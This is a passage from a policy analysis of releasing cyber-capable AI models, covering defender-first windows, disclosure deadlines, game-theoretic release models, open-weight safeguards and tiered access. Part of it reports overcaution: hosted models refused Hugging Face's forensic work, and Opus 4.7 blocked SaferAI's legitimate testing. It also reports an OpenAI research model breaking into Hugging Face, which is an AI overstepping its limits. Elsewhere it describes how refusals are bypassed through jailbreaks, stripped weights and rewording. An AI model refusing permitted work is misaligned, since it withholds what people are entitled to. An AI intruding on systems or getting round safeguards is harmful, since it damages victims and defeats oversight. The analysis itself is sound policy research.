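Anthropic soon widened the group anyway, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into a broader program with several levels of access. OpenAI had favored wider, graded access from early on.

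Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, accept that restricted access gives defenders time. They had themselves proposed small coalitions of "keystone defenders" in 2025. But they argue that neither company has a plan for turning access into protection where it is most needed. Hospitals, utilities and ports have old systems, few security staff and services they cannot easily interrupt, so a model login does little for them. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* quotes Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, who considers it an open question how much organizations with fewer resources will benefit.

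Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the most exposed defenders first, pay for tools that fit their systems, and send engineers to install them. They cite a US health research program that is spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. They also suggest working through the security and cloud companies that already serve many small customers, to protect more of them without giving each one the model. They assume that open models trail by about eight months, which is longer than most recent measurements show, so defenders probably have less time than they expected.

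The disagreement over group size depends partly on whether defenders are short of access to the model or short of people to make repairs. The open-source figures suggest they are short of people. By 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports and patched 629, leaving at least 3,000 acknowledged but not fixed, in some cases because there was nothing to fix. More outsiders searching the same code would add to that number. By contrast, a company with its own engineers can repair what it finds, so admitting more such companies adds repair capacity as well as access.

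OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security tools for organizations with limited resources that protect essential services. The subsidy removes only one of the obstacles that Ee and Kraprayoon describe, the price of the tools. A water utility would still need someone to test a patch and choose a night to restart the pumps.

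## How long should the delay before public release be?

Security researchers have set similar delays for individual software flaws for years. Someone who finds a bug in another company's software usually reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Until then, the company has a head start on attackers. A defender-first window applies the same idea to a tool that finds thousands of bugs, so research on disclosure deadlines is the closest precedent for deciding how long the window should last.

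### Deadlines for a single flaw

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a planner, such as a public body that coordinates reports, and a software vendor. The planner sets a protected period during which a flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Without a protected period, attackers would learn of each flaw before a fix existed, but if the period never ended, the vendor could delay the patch because its customers bear much of the damage from break-ins. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the period to speed up the patch, which sometimes comes out just as the period ends.

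When Arora and colleagues modeled a vendor that chooses the quality of its patch, a longer protected period did not always produce a better patch. They also found that when users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, the planner has more leverage over the vendor, so the best period is shorter.

Secrecy protects users less if attackers can find the flaw on their own. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a hacker who must spend effort searching for flaws and users who decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes the hacker little effort, because such a hacker would attack even without disclosure.

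The usual deadline has been 90 days, which was made popular by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Willis (2021) announced that if the vendor patched in time, Project Zero would withhold the technical details for another 30 days so that users could install the update. Willis (2025) reported that much of the remaining delay came before users had an update to install, because companies that build on another company's product had not yet included its fix in their own updates.

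Google Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models make it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same bug. They also let attackers turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that Silvanovich considers zero a reasonable estimate of the time needed. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed bugs to attackers.

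Anthropic made a similar change three days later. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The old limit was 90 days. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the company said it was seeing the same bugs rediscovered more often as models improved.

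The shorter deadlines may not give volunteers enough time, since they were already far behind on Anthropic's reports. ITPro quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the new deadlines will not cover findings that no human has reviewed, and that maintainers get 30 more days on serious bugs already past the old deadline.

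### From secret flaws to a better model

Shorter deadlines reduce the advantage that secrecy used to give defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the release of the AI model itself could provide a substitute. Defenders would have a better model than attackers for a while, even if both sides could eventually find the same flaws.

Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The AI lab moves first. It can release the new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders immediately and to attackers W weeks later, or keep it from both sides (an embargo). A side without the new model uses the previous generation.

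A defender and an attacker then race over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and the attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which AI model the side has, and a side can retry a failed attempt the next week. Shipping takes a week and always succeeds. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also take a shortcut by comparing the patched code with the old code.

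In Landolt and colleagues' model, a working exploit does one unit of damage per week, multiplied by the share of machines that still lack the patch. After the patch ships, that share falls by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches zero in nine weeks. They derived this rate from a report that software companies take 63 days, or nine weeks, on average to remediate a flaw. But if the last machine gets the patch after nine weeks, the average machine gets it after about five, so the model's rollout is nearly twice as fast as the reported average.

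The game has a single solution, which they compute by starting from the last week and working backward to the first. The lab then picks the window with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − c × W

where c is the cost to the lab of each week of delay. Nobody publishes that cost. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05 units of damage per week, a value they chose from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the full 48 weeks. The choice partly builds in a window of intermediate length, although a window of some length remained best at every delay cost they tried for the release of Mythos Preview.

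Two of their simplifications bias the estimated harm in opposite directions. They assume each side knows exactly how far the other has got, which helps the defender more than it would in reality and so understates the harm. They also assume the attacker cares only about doing damage and not about the cost of an attack, which overstates it.

### A panel of simulated experts

Nobody can observe the weekly success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them in the roles of five experts: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona read the developers' documentation and the same results from tests of attack and defense skills, then estimated the chance that one attempt at each step would succeed. The table shows the panel's averages for the steps that do not depend on a published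 patch.

| Model | Find the flaw | Write an exploit | Write a patch | Test the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview nearly doubles the chance of writing an exploit but raises the defender's rates for writing and testing patches by about a quarter.

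When both sides always have the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. Total damage falls slightly, and the defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22 (closer to zero is better). Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

A one-generation gap helps much more. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker is limited to Opus 4.6, attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improves to −9.47.

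To find the best window, they drew 150 sets of success rates for each of the four steps between successive models, based on the averages and spread of the panel's opinions. A defender-first window beat both immediate release and an embargo in 80 to 95% of the draws, depending on the step. For the release of Mythos Preview, the median best window was 12 weeks with one flaw. With two flaws, they calculate a best window of 24 weeks, which lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

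The 80 to 95% figure covers only the disagreement among the five personas. All five run on the same underlying model and read the same evidence, so they probably share many of its mistakes, and the true uncertainty is larger.

The gains also level off quickly. A 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, compared with 3.75 in the test of a one-generation gap, where the attacker apparently stays behind for all 48 weeks. If the two results come from the same setup, the second 24 weeks add only 0.27 units and cost the lab 1.2 at the chosen rate, so the lab has little reason to wait longer.

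### The race in weeks

If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.31 each week, it takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. The next table converts the success rates to average times in this way and adds up the steps. It is a new calculation from the panel's averages. It leaves out the shortcut through published patches and covers a single flaw that both sides start looking for on the same day.

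| AI model on both sides | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker's path is shorter and that, without some advantage, the defender finishes after the attacker. On these averages, that is true only from Opus 4.5 onward. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch more than four weeks before the attacker is ready, because the early models were much worse at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches. But if the average machine gets the patch five weeks after it ships, the two sides are about level with GPT-4o, and the attacker is ahead with every later model.

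If the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is about three weeks ahead. Delaying public release limits the attacker to Opus 4.6. The attacker then needs 11.7 weeks and the defender 10.2, so the defender ships first by a week and a half. The rollout has barely begun when the attacker finishes, so the delay reduces attacks by only about a fifth.

The best window doubles with a second flaw, probably because the model's defender works on one flaw at a time. At Mythos rates, one flaw takes about 10 weeks and two take about 20, and the recommended windows are slightly longer, at 12 and 24 weeks. Real defenders work in parallel, as Mozilla did when it fixed 423 bugs in a month, so the number of flaws in the model represents the size of the backlog relative to the people available to clear it, not an actual count.

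The best window gets shorter as models improve, because both sides finish sooner. When there was a single flaw, the median best window was 25 weeks for the move from GPT-4o to o4-mini and 19 weeks for the move to Opus 4.5, compared with 11 and 12 weeks for the two most recent moves.

Attackers can probably turn published patches into exploits faster than they do in the model. The panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of doing so, or more than three weeks on average, while Silvanovich puts the time close to zero. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate affected their results less than any other. But an attacker who starts only when the patch ships, and needs one round to copy it, can still do about three units of damage to a single flaw's users during the rollout. Delaying a model's release cannot prevent that damage if the previous generation of models can already write such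 exploits. The open-weight GLM 5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into exploits before users received them.

### When the attacker gets the model anyway

These results assume that the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole window. The evidence on open models and leaks makes that unlikely if the window lasts several months.

The next table relaxes the assumption. The defender has Mythos Preview from the start and needs 10.2 weeks on average to ship. The attacker begins with Opus 4.6 and switches to a substitute as capable as Mythos Preview at the time shown, keeping its progress. The figures are new calculations from the same success rates, again for a single flaw and without the shortcut.

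| When the attacker gets an equivalent model | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Who finishes first on average |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by about 3 weeks |
| After 4 weeks | 8.4 weeks | Attacker, by nearly 2 weeks |
| After 9 weeks | 9.8 weeks | Attacker, by a few days |
| After 17 weeks (four months) | 11.1 weeks | Defender, by about a week |
| At a constant rate, four months on average | 10.1 weeks | Level |
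| Not during the race | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by a week and a half |

The break-even point is between ten and eleven weeks. In this simple race, a defender-first window therefore keeps more than half of its benefit if an open model arrives after exactly four months, which is at the short end of the measured lags. A leak on the first day, like the one reported for Mythos Preview, eliminates the benefit. If substitutes arrive at random at a constant average rate, some attackers get one early and the defender's lead disappears.

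The table covers flaws that defenders start on as soon as they get the model. If defenders reach a flaw in the eighth week and an open model arrives in the seventeenth, they have nine weeks to deal with it, and the attacker is slightly ahead again. With a long backlog, many flaws will be in that position.

The best length also depends on when an equivalent open model will appear. Suppose everyone knows that one will appear in week 17. Extending the window past that date no longer holds attackers back, but each extra week still lowers the lab's payoff by 0.05. If the payoff would otherwise rise steadily to a peak at 24 weeks, the best window is 17 weeks. The 12-week window for one flaw stays the same because it ends before the open model appears.

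Uncertainty about when the attacker will get a substitute also shortens the best window, because another week of secrecy helps only if the attacker still has none. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate with an average wait of four months, the chance that the attacker has no substitute is about 50% after 12 weeks and 25% after 24. The 24th week is then worth roughly a quarter of its value in the model, which has about the same effect on that week as raising the delay cost from 0.05 to 0.20. Landolt and colleagues report that the best window shrinks in steps as the delay cost rises, so their 24-week window is probably too long. This approximation ignores how both sides might change their plans when they expect a substitute.

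The best window is longer when substitution is slower. In Commey's analysis, sophisticated adversaries wait more than a year on average, and the best window is 1.72 years, several times as long as either figure in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

Landolt and colleagues use Project Glasswing, which launched on 7 April, as their example. A 12-week window from that date would have ended on 30 June, about two months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. A 24-week window would have ended on 22 September, about three weeks after the weights' release.

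A developer could promise to release the weights after a set number of weeks or when a comparable open model appears, whichever comes first. Disclosure policies for software bugs already work this way. Project Zero may publish its own details of a bug once someone else has done so, and Anthropic may shorten its wait after a patch if the details are already public. Somebody would have to decide which models count as comparable, and testers disagreed about this by two to three months for GLM-5.3. The rule also does nothing about a stolen copy that nobody knows about.

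The game has only one attacker and one defender, but in practice access varies within both groups. If a fifth of attacks come from groups with a leaked copy of the model, the window's benefit shrinks by roughly a fifth, but it still delays other attackers, including opportunistic ones. The game also leaves out defenders who lack the model during the window, and counts only the lab's losses from delay. Including the excluded defenders' losses would shorten the best window or justify giving more of them early access.

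Landolt and colleagues also acknowledge that the lab may choose a shorter delay than society would want, because it weighs what it loses by delaying against the defender's welfare. Their game leaves out rival labs, and a rival that could take the market during the delay would presumably make the lab more impatient.

### Time that defenders may not use

The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* tries the next step every week in which trying would reduce damage, so giving it more time cannot make it slower. The vendor in the 2008 disclosure model, by contrast, patches more slowly than is best for society unless it faces a deadline. Some Glasswing partners may resemble that vendor, and a window with no end date would then give them little reason to hurry.

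Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, combines the window with liability, meaning the share of the harm from a breach that the defender must pay for. In the paper's model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. The window determines how long the bank can search before the attacker starts, and liability determines how hard it searches during that time.

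Gans finds that partial liability can be best even when the bank has a head start, because the attacker reacts to the bank's repairs. Full liability makes the bank bear the whole cost of its carelessness, but if the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws soon, it has a reason to search for them faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stricter liability makes the bank spend an extra $3 million on repairs, which would cut expected losses by $5 million if the attacker kept its old pace. If the attacker speeds up and cancels half of that saving, the bank has spent $3 million to avoid $2.5 million of harm.

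A longer window reduces the problem because the bank can act on its stronger incentives before the attacker gains access. The best level of liability therefore never falls as the window gets longer, and full liability is best when the window is long enough. But a longer window also makes everyone else wait for the model. When wide access is valuable, the best policy can be a short window with partial liability. In other cases, it is best to withhold the model or release it immediately. The analysis covers a bank that has few flaws to begin with, unlike the open-source projects with thousands of unpatched reports.

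Gans also finds that giving both sides better search tools makes staged access the right choice in more situations, but does not necessarily lengthen the defenders' exclusive period. *The Oracle's Gambit* similarly finds that an exclusive window remains best as models improve, but that the window should get shorter.

A government could make such a wait compulsory, but Qi (2026) argues in a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, that this could backfire. In Qi's analysis, two firms race to release and the first takes the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than would be best for society. If the law requires a fixed wait between announcing a model and releasing it, firms announce earlier by the length of the wait. When the wait is shorter than the time they would have taken anyway, the release date stays the same and the public gets a less finished model.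 A minimum quality standard does better in this analysis because it constrains quality directly.

This result applies more to faulty products than to misuse, because Qi assumes that a better model does less harm, while a model that is better at finding flaws can do more harm in the wrong hands. The incentive to start the waiting period early still applies to a defender-first window. A lab that must give defenders four months of exclusive access might give them an earlier, weaker version of the model to meet its planned release date. Defenders would then spend the window with a less capable tool than attackers receive at the end of it.

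The result also assumes that the firm stops developing the model once it announces it, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug during regulatory review. But a developer may keep working on its model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. A developer that improves the model during the window needs to give each new version to the selected defenders, or the public release will include capabilities they have not had time to prepare for.

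## What changes when safeguards differ between tiers?

A defender-first window ends when the developer publishes the weights, and so do most of the developer's protections, leaving only those included in the released file.

| Protection | On a hosted model | On published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | The developer applies them to every account | Only a company that hosts a copy can apply them, and only to its own customers |
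| Monitoring | The developer can see all traffic | Nobody else sees what a user does on a private machine |
| Classifiers that screen requests | The developer can update them at any time | A user can leave them switched off |
| Trained refusals | The developer can correct them after release | They work by default, but a skilled user can remove them |
| Filtered training data | It limits what the model knows | It limits the model in the same way, unless a user teaches it the missing material |

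Publishing a model's weights also makes its users responsible for supervision. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organization running the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines has to manage access, logging, monitoring and testing itself. A bank can do that for its staff, but an attacker has no reason to monitor or restrict their own use.

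Companies that host open models for others can add their own screening. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes one tool that each host can choose to use, Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

### How much misuse must the defaults prevent?

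Commey's Corollary 1 weighs the opportunistic misuse that default safeguards deter against the legitimate work they hinder. It subtracts the welfare of minimally restricted open weights from that of safeguarded open weights:

advantage of safeguards = (δm − βfd + b_G − b_O)/ρ + I_O − I_G

Opportunistic adversaries would do m units of harm each year with minimally restricted weights, and the safeguards deter a share δ of that harm. Defenders' capability under open release is d, the safeguards reduce it by a share f, and each unit of capability prevents β units of harm. The wider yearly benefits of openness are b_G with safeguards and b_O without. Dividing by the discount rate ρ turns a yearly amount that never ends into one total. The last two terms are the irreversibility costs, which Commey sets higher for minimally restricted weights.

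Suppose casual attackers would do 0.60 units of harm a year with an unprotected model, and defenders using it would prevent 1.00. Safeguards reduce the harm defenders prevent by 15% and everyone else's benefits by 0.05 a year, but they also reduce the irreversibility cost by 0.10. The table shows the result for two levels of deterrence, with ρ at 0.35. All of these inputs are invented.

| | Safeguards deter 50% | Safeguards deter 10% |
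|---|---|---|
| Misuse avoided each year | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Defensive work lost each year | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Wider benefits lost each year | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Yearly balance | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Balance over all years | 0.29 | −0.40 |
| Lower irreversibility cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Advantage of safeguards | 0.39 | −0.30 |

The developer should ship the default safeguards if they deter more than about 28% of the misuse, and leave them out if they deter less.

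Commey's baseline sets deterrence at 62% and friction at 13%. In the full model, where harm follows a curve instead of the straight line in Corollary 1, safeguarded weights produce 0.84 more units of welfare than minimally restricted ones. With the other baseline values unchanged, safeguarded weights stay ahead until deterrence falls to about 14%. Friction matters little in the full model because defenders are already ahead of adversaries after an open release, and each extra unit of capability then prevents only about 0.4 units of harm.

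The irreversibility advantage is open to some doubt, because if one skilled user strips the safeguards and uploads the result, nobody can recall that copy either. Without the advantage, the break-even level of deterrence rises from 14% to 22%.

A copy with the safeguards stripped out also lowers δ, the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter. Commey holds δ constant. Suppose instead that the safeguards deter 62% of this misuse for a year, and then deter none because a stripped copy is easy to find. At Commey's discount rate, the first year carries about 30% of the total weight, so this is equivalent to a permanent deterrence of 18%, which lies between the two break-even levels. Defenders could also use the stripped copy to avoid the friction the safeguards cause them, but a hospital's lawyers may not let it run a model modified by a stranger.

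### What the refusals stop

Nobody has measured deterrence directly. The available tests measure how often a model refuses, and open models hardly ever refuse hacking tasks. In AISI's July comparison, safeguards on the open models barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied when asked again a few times. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 likewise found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

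SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in August 2026 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks that could be used for medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with its trained refusals intact. The model refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose. Published jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused in 10 tasks that required it to develop a working exploit over as many as 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

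SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to CAISI's second set than to its first. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on how a request is worded. It will probably refuse to help someone attack a named hospital, but it won't refuse if someone gives it a vulnerable program and tells it to keep working until it has control of the machine.

Commey's 62% could therefore be about right for one kind of opportunistic adversary and far too high for another. If the defaults deter 80% of people who state a malicious purpose and nobody who assigns the model a technical task, the first group must account for 78% of the misuse for the overall figure to be 62%, but only 18% for it to reach the break-even level of 14%. The first group will presumably shrink as more people use tools that turn a short instruction into a long technical task.

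Weak refusals also hinder defenders less. If a model refuses no hacking tasks, δ and f are both close to zero for that work, and safeguarded open weights are almost the same as minimally restricted ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refuse almost no exploit development tasks, though GLM-5.2 refuses plainly worded malicious requests more often.

Strong refusals on hosted models can deter misuse, but they can also obstruct legitimate work. Opus 4.7 blocked the work of SaferAI, a legitimate tester, which is evidence of both effects. Hosted safeguards can also be bypassed. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though a host can fix such a weakness once it learns of it.

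### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It released the hosted model in late October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the later stages of training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

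It then compared two versions of the model on an internal test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for Moonshot's earlier model and a rival's.

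| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of those, about a sixth. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attacker could make up the difference by trying each task between four and five times instead of three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the attacker would need more attempts, and some tasks would stay out of reach.

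The order of the scores matters more to Moonshot's justification. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's open model without the data removal, but it scored below. By that standard a small cut was enough, though both the test and the comparison with rivals are Moonshot's own. Moonshot also had reasons beyond caution. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

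Filtering was more effective in experiments with biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

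Timing helps to explain why Moonshot got less from data filtering. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before the model had learned anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, which was enough to solve a third of the test.

Hacking skill is also harder to separate from the model's other uses. Writing good software requires recognizing the mistakes that attackers look for, but it doesn't require knowing anything about pathogens. Moonshot's test also supplied the code and a hint, so a model could pass it by reasoning well about code. The biology models could also use information supplied to them.

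Corollary 1 leaves out one advantage of filtering. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries get the same capability from both kinds of open weights because they strip the defaults. But if the material was filtered out of the training data, they would have to train the model on it, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. So filtering can reduce what both sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries gain.

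Defenders lose the capability too. A maintainer who wants to build an exploit to prove that a bug is serious gets the weaker model. The comparison Maier describes covers only exploits, so it doesn't show how much worse the released model became at finding and patching bugs, which is most of what defenders want it for.

### Checking the user as well as the request

A developer that hosts its model can avoid some of this trade-off by applying different safeguards to different people. OpenAI has done so through Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its wider security project, Daybreak. OpenAI widened the program in April 2026, a week after Project Glasswing began, arguing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The Standard reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams through checks that it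 hoped to automate.

By the GPT-5.5 generation, the program had three levels. Ordinary users got standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the model for most defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and checking patches. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused the fewest requests, and its users had to pass stronger checks. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the two restricted tiers got their current names, Blue and Red, in August.

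| Tier | Who qualifies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Anyone | General work, including software development, under standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified companies and security practitioners | Authorized defensive work with fewer refusals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers, under stricter checks | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development, with specialized models |
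| Anthropic, Claude Fable | Anyone | General work; classifiers block penetration testing and most biology research tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | Security and biomedical organizations that apply and win approval | The same underlying model with looser safeguards |

OpenAI judges each application on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Approval covers only systems that the user has permission to test. An administrator has to enable access for a particular user or project, so a thief who takes over an ordinary employee's account doesn't automatically get the permissive version. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then also has to turn on reduced refusals for each request.

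Access to the strongest tier is narrower still. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of Red customers, because of concern that it could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks and meanwhile gave them all the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI used the new model to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

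Anthropic's public and restricted products are the same model with different safeguards, so a Fable user and a Mythos user differ in what they may ask. OpenAI, by contrast, gives its top tier specialized models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes the company's statement that GPT-6 Cyber beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most hacking tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". A defender outside the Red tier therefore gets a less capable model and more refusals. In Commey's terms, that defender faces friction and also loses some usefulness.

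Like checks on requests, checks on users can fail, as the distillers' fraudulent accounts and the leak of Mythos Preview showed. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supports verified access for defenders but concedes that an intruder can steal the credentials. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, along with monitoring and more frequent check-ins when a request involves high-risk behavior.

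Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open models with the guardrails removed. A test by the company Vals gives this some support. On two simulated corporate networks, a DeepSeek open model completed 73% of the hacking tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best restricted model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3 in tokens, while one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46.

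On those figures, an attacker without access to Daybreak would score about eight points lower on the test with an open model and spend less. A defender without access could make the same switch, and Ryan Krishnan, who runs Vals, expects the price alone to draw defenders toward open models. For both, the restricted tier matters mostly for tasks that open models still fail. Vals chose tasks on which open and restricted models perform similarly, but open models do much worse on harder exploits.

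### Hugging Face's forensic work

The best-documented case of friction is Hugging Face's response to its July 2026 break-in by an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards.

The security team wanted AI agents to work out from its log what the intruder had done, which login credentials it had exposed and what traces to look for on other machines. Hugging Face said the hosted models refused because their safeguards treated the evidence itself as offensive cyber activity.

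Using a self-hosted copy of the Chinese model GLM 5.2, the team finished in hours an analysis it estimated would usually take days. CAISI's tests suggest why the model didn't refuse the work, since with its refusal behavior intact it refused none of the technical exploit tasks.

That last point limits how much the case supports Corollary 1. The case compares the friction of a hosted model with that of a self-hosted one whose defaults were probably still in place, so it gives a reason to keep open weights available but not to publish them with fewer safeguards.

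Other conclusions drawn from the case go further than the evidence. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched trial, so it is unknown how often hosted models refuse such work, how long the providers would have needed to lift the block, or how much of the speed came from GLM 5.2 itself. Ondrejka attributes the refusals to default safety systems, and OpenAI's program for verified defenders already covered malware analysis by then, so an approved account might not have been refused. The case also doesn't show that ordinary hosted access caused the break-in, or that publishing more weights would have prevented it.

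Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared victim, with the servers and staff to switch to an open model during an emergency. A hospital would probably have had to send its evidence to an outside company hosting the model.

The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. They disagree about how quickly access makes defenders safer, and a single response by an expert team doesn't settle that.

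Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that those models reject. Commey suggests that this fallback need not be a published model, since a developer could supply one for an operator to run on its own systems. The alternative is an emergency mode on the hosted service, in which the provider authorizes a named responder for a single case, isolates the work, keeps tamper-evident logs, and reviews everything afterwards. This mode would also have to withstand stolen credentials, because an intruder could use them to pose as the responder.

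Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to military commands and has a commercial interest in the access rules, wants qualified defenders approved in advance, with emergency onboarding for the rest during a major incident. Ondrejka also proposes measuring how long it takes an authorized defender to get the best available tool. This would put friction in the same units as the other delays, but Ondrejka says nobody in the United States currently records this time.

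## Which release policy comes out best, and what decides the ranking?

A refusal that stops a criminal can also shut out a hospital, and the two effects are hard to weigh against each other without a common unit. Commey therefore gives each release policy a single score for the welfare of society as a whole, rather than one company's profit. Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary.

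### What goes into the score

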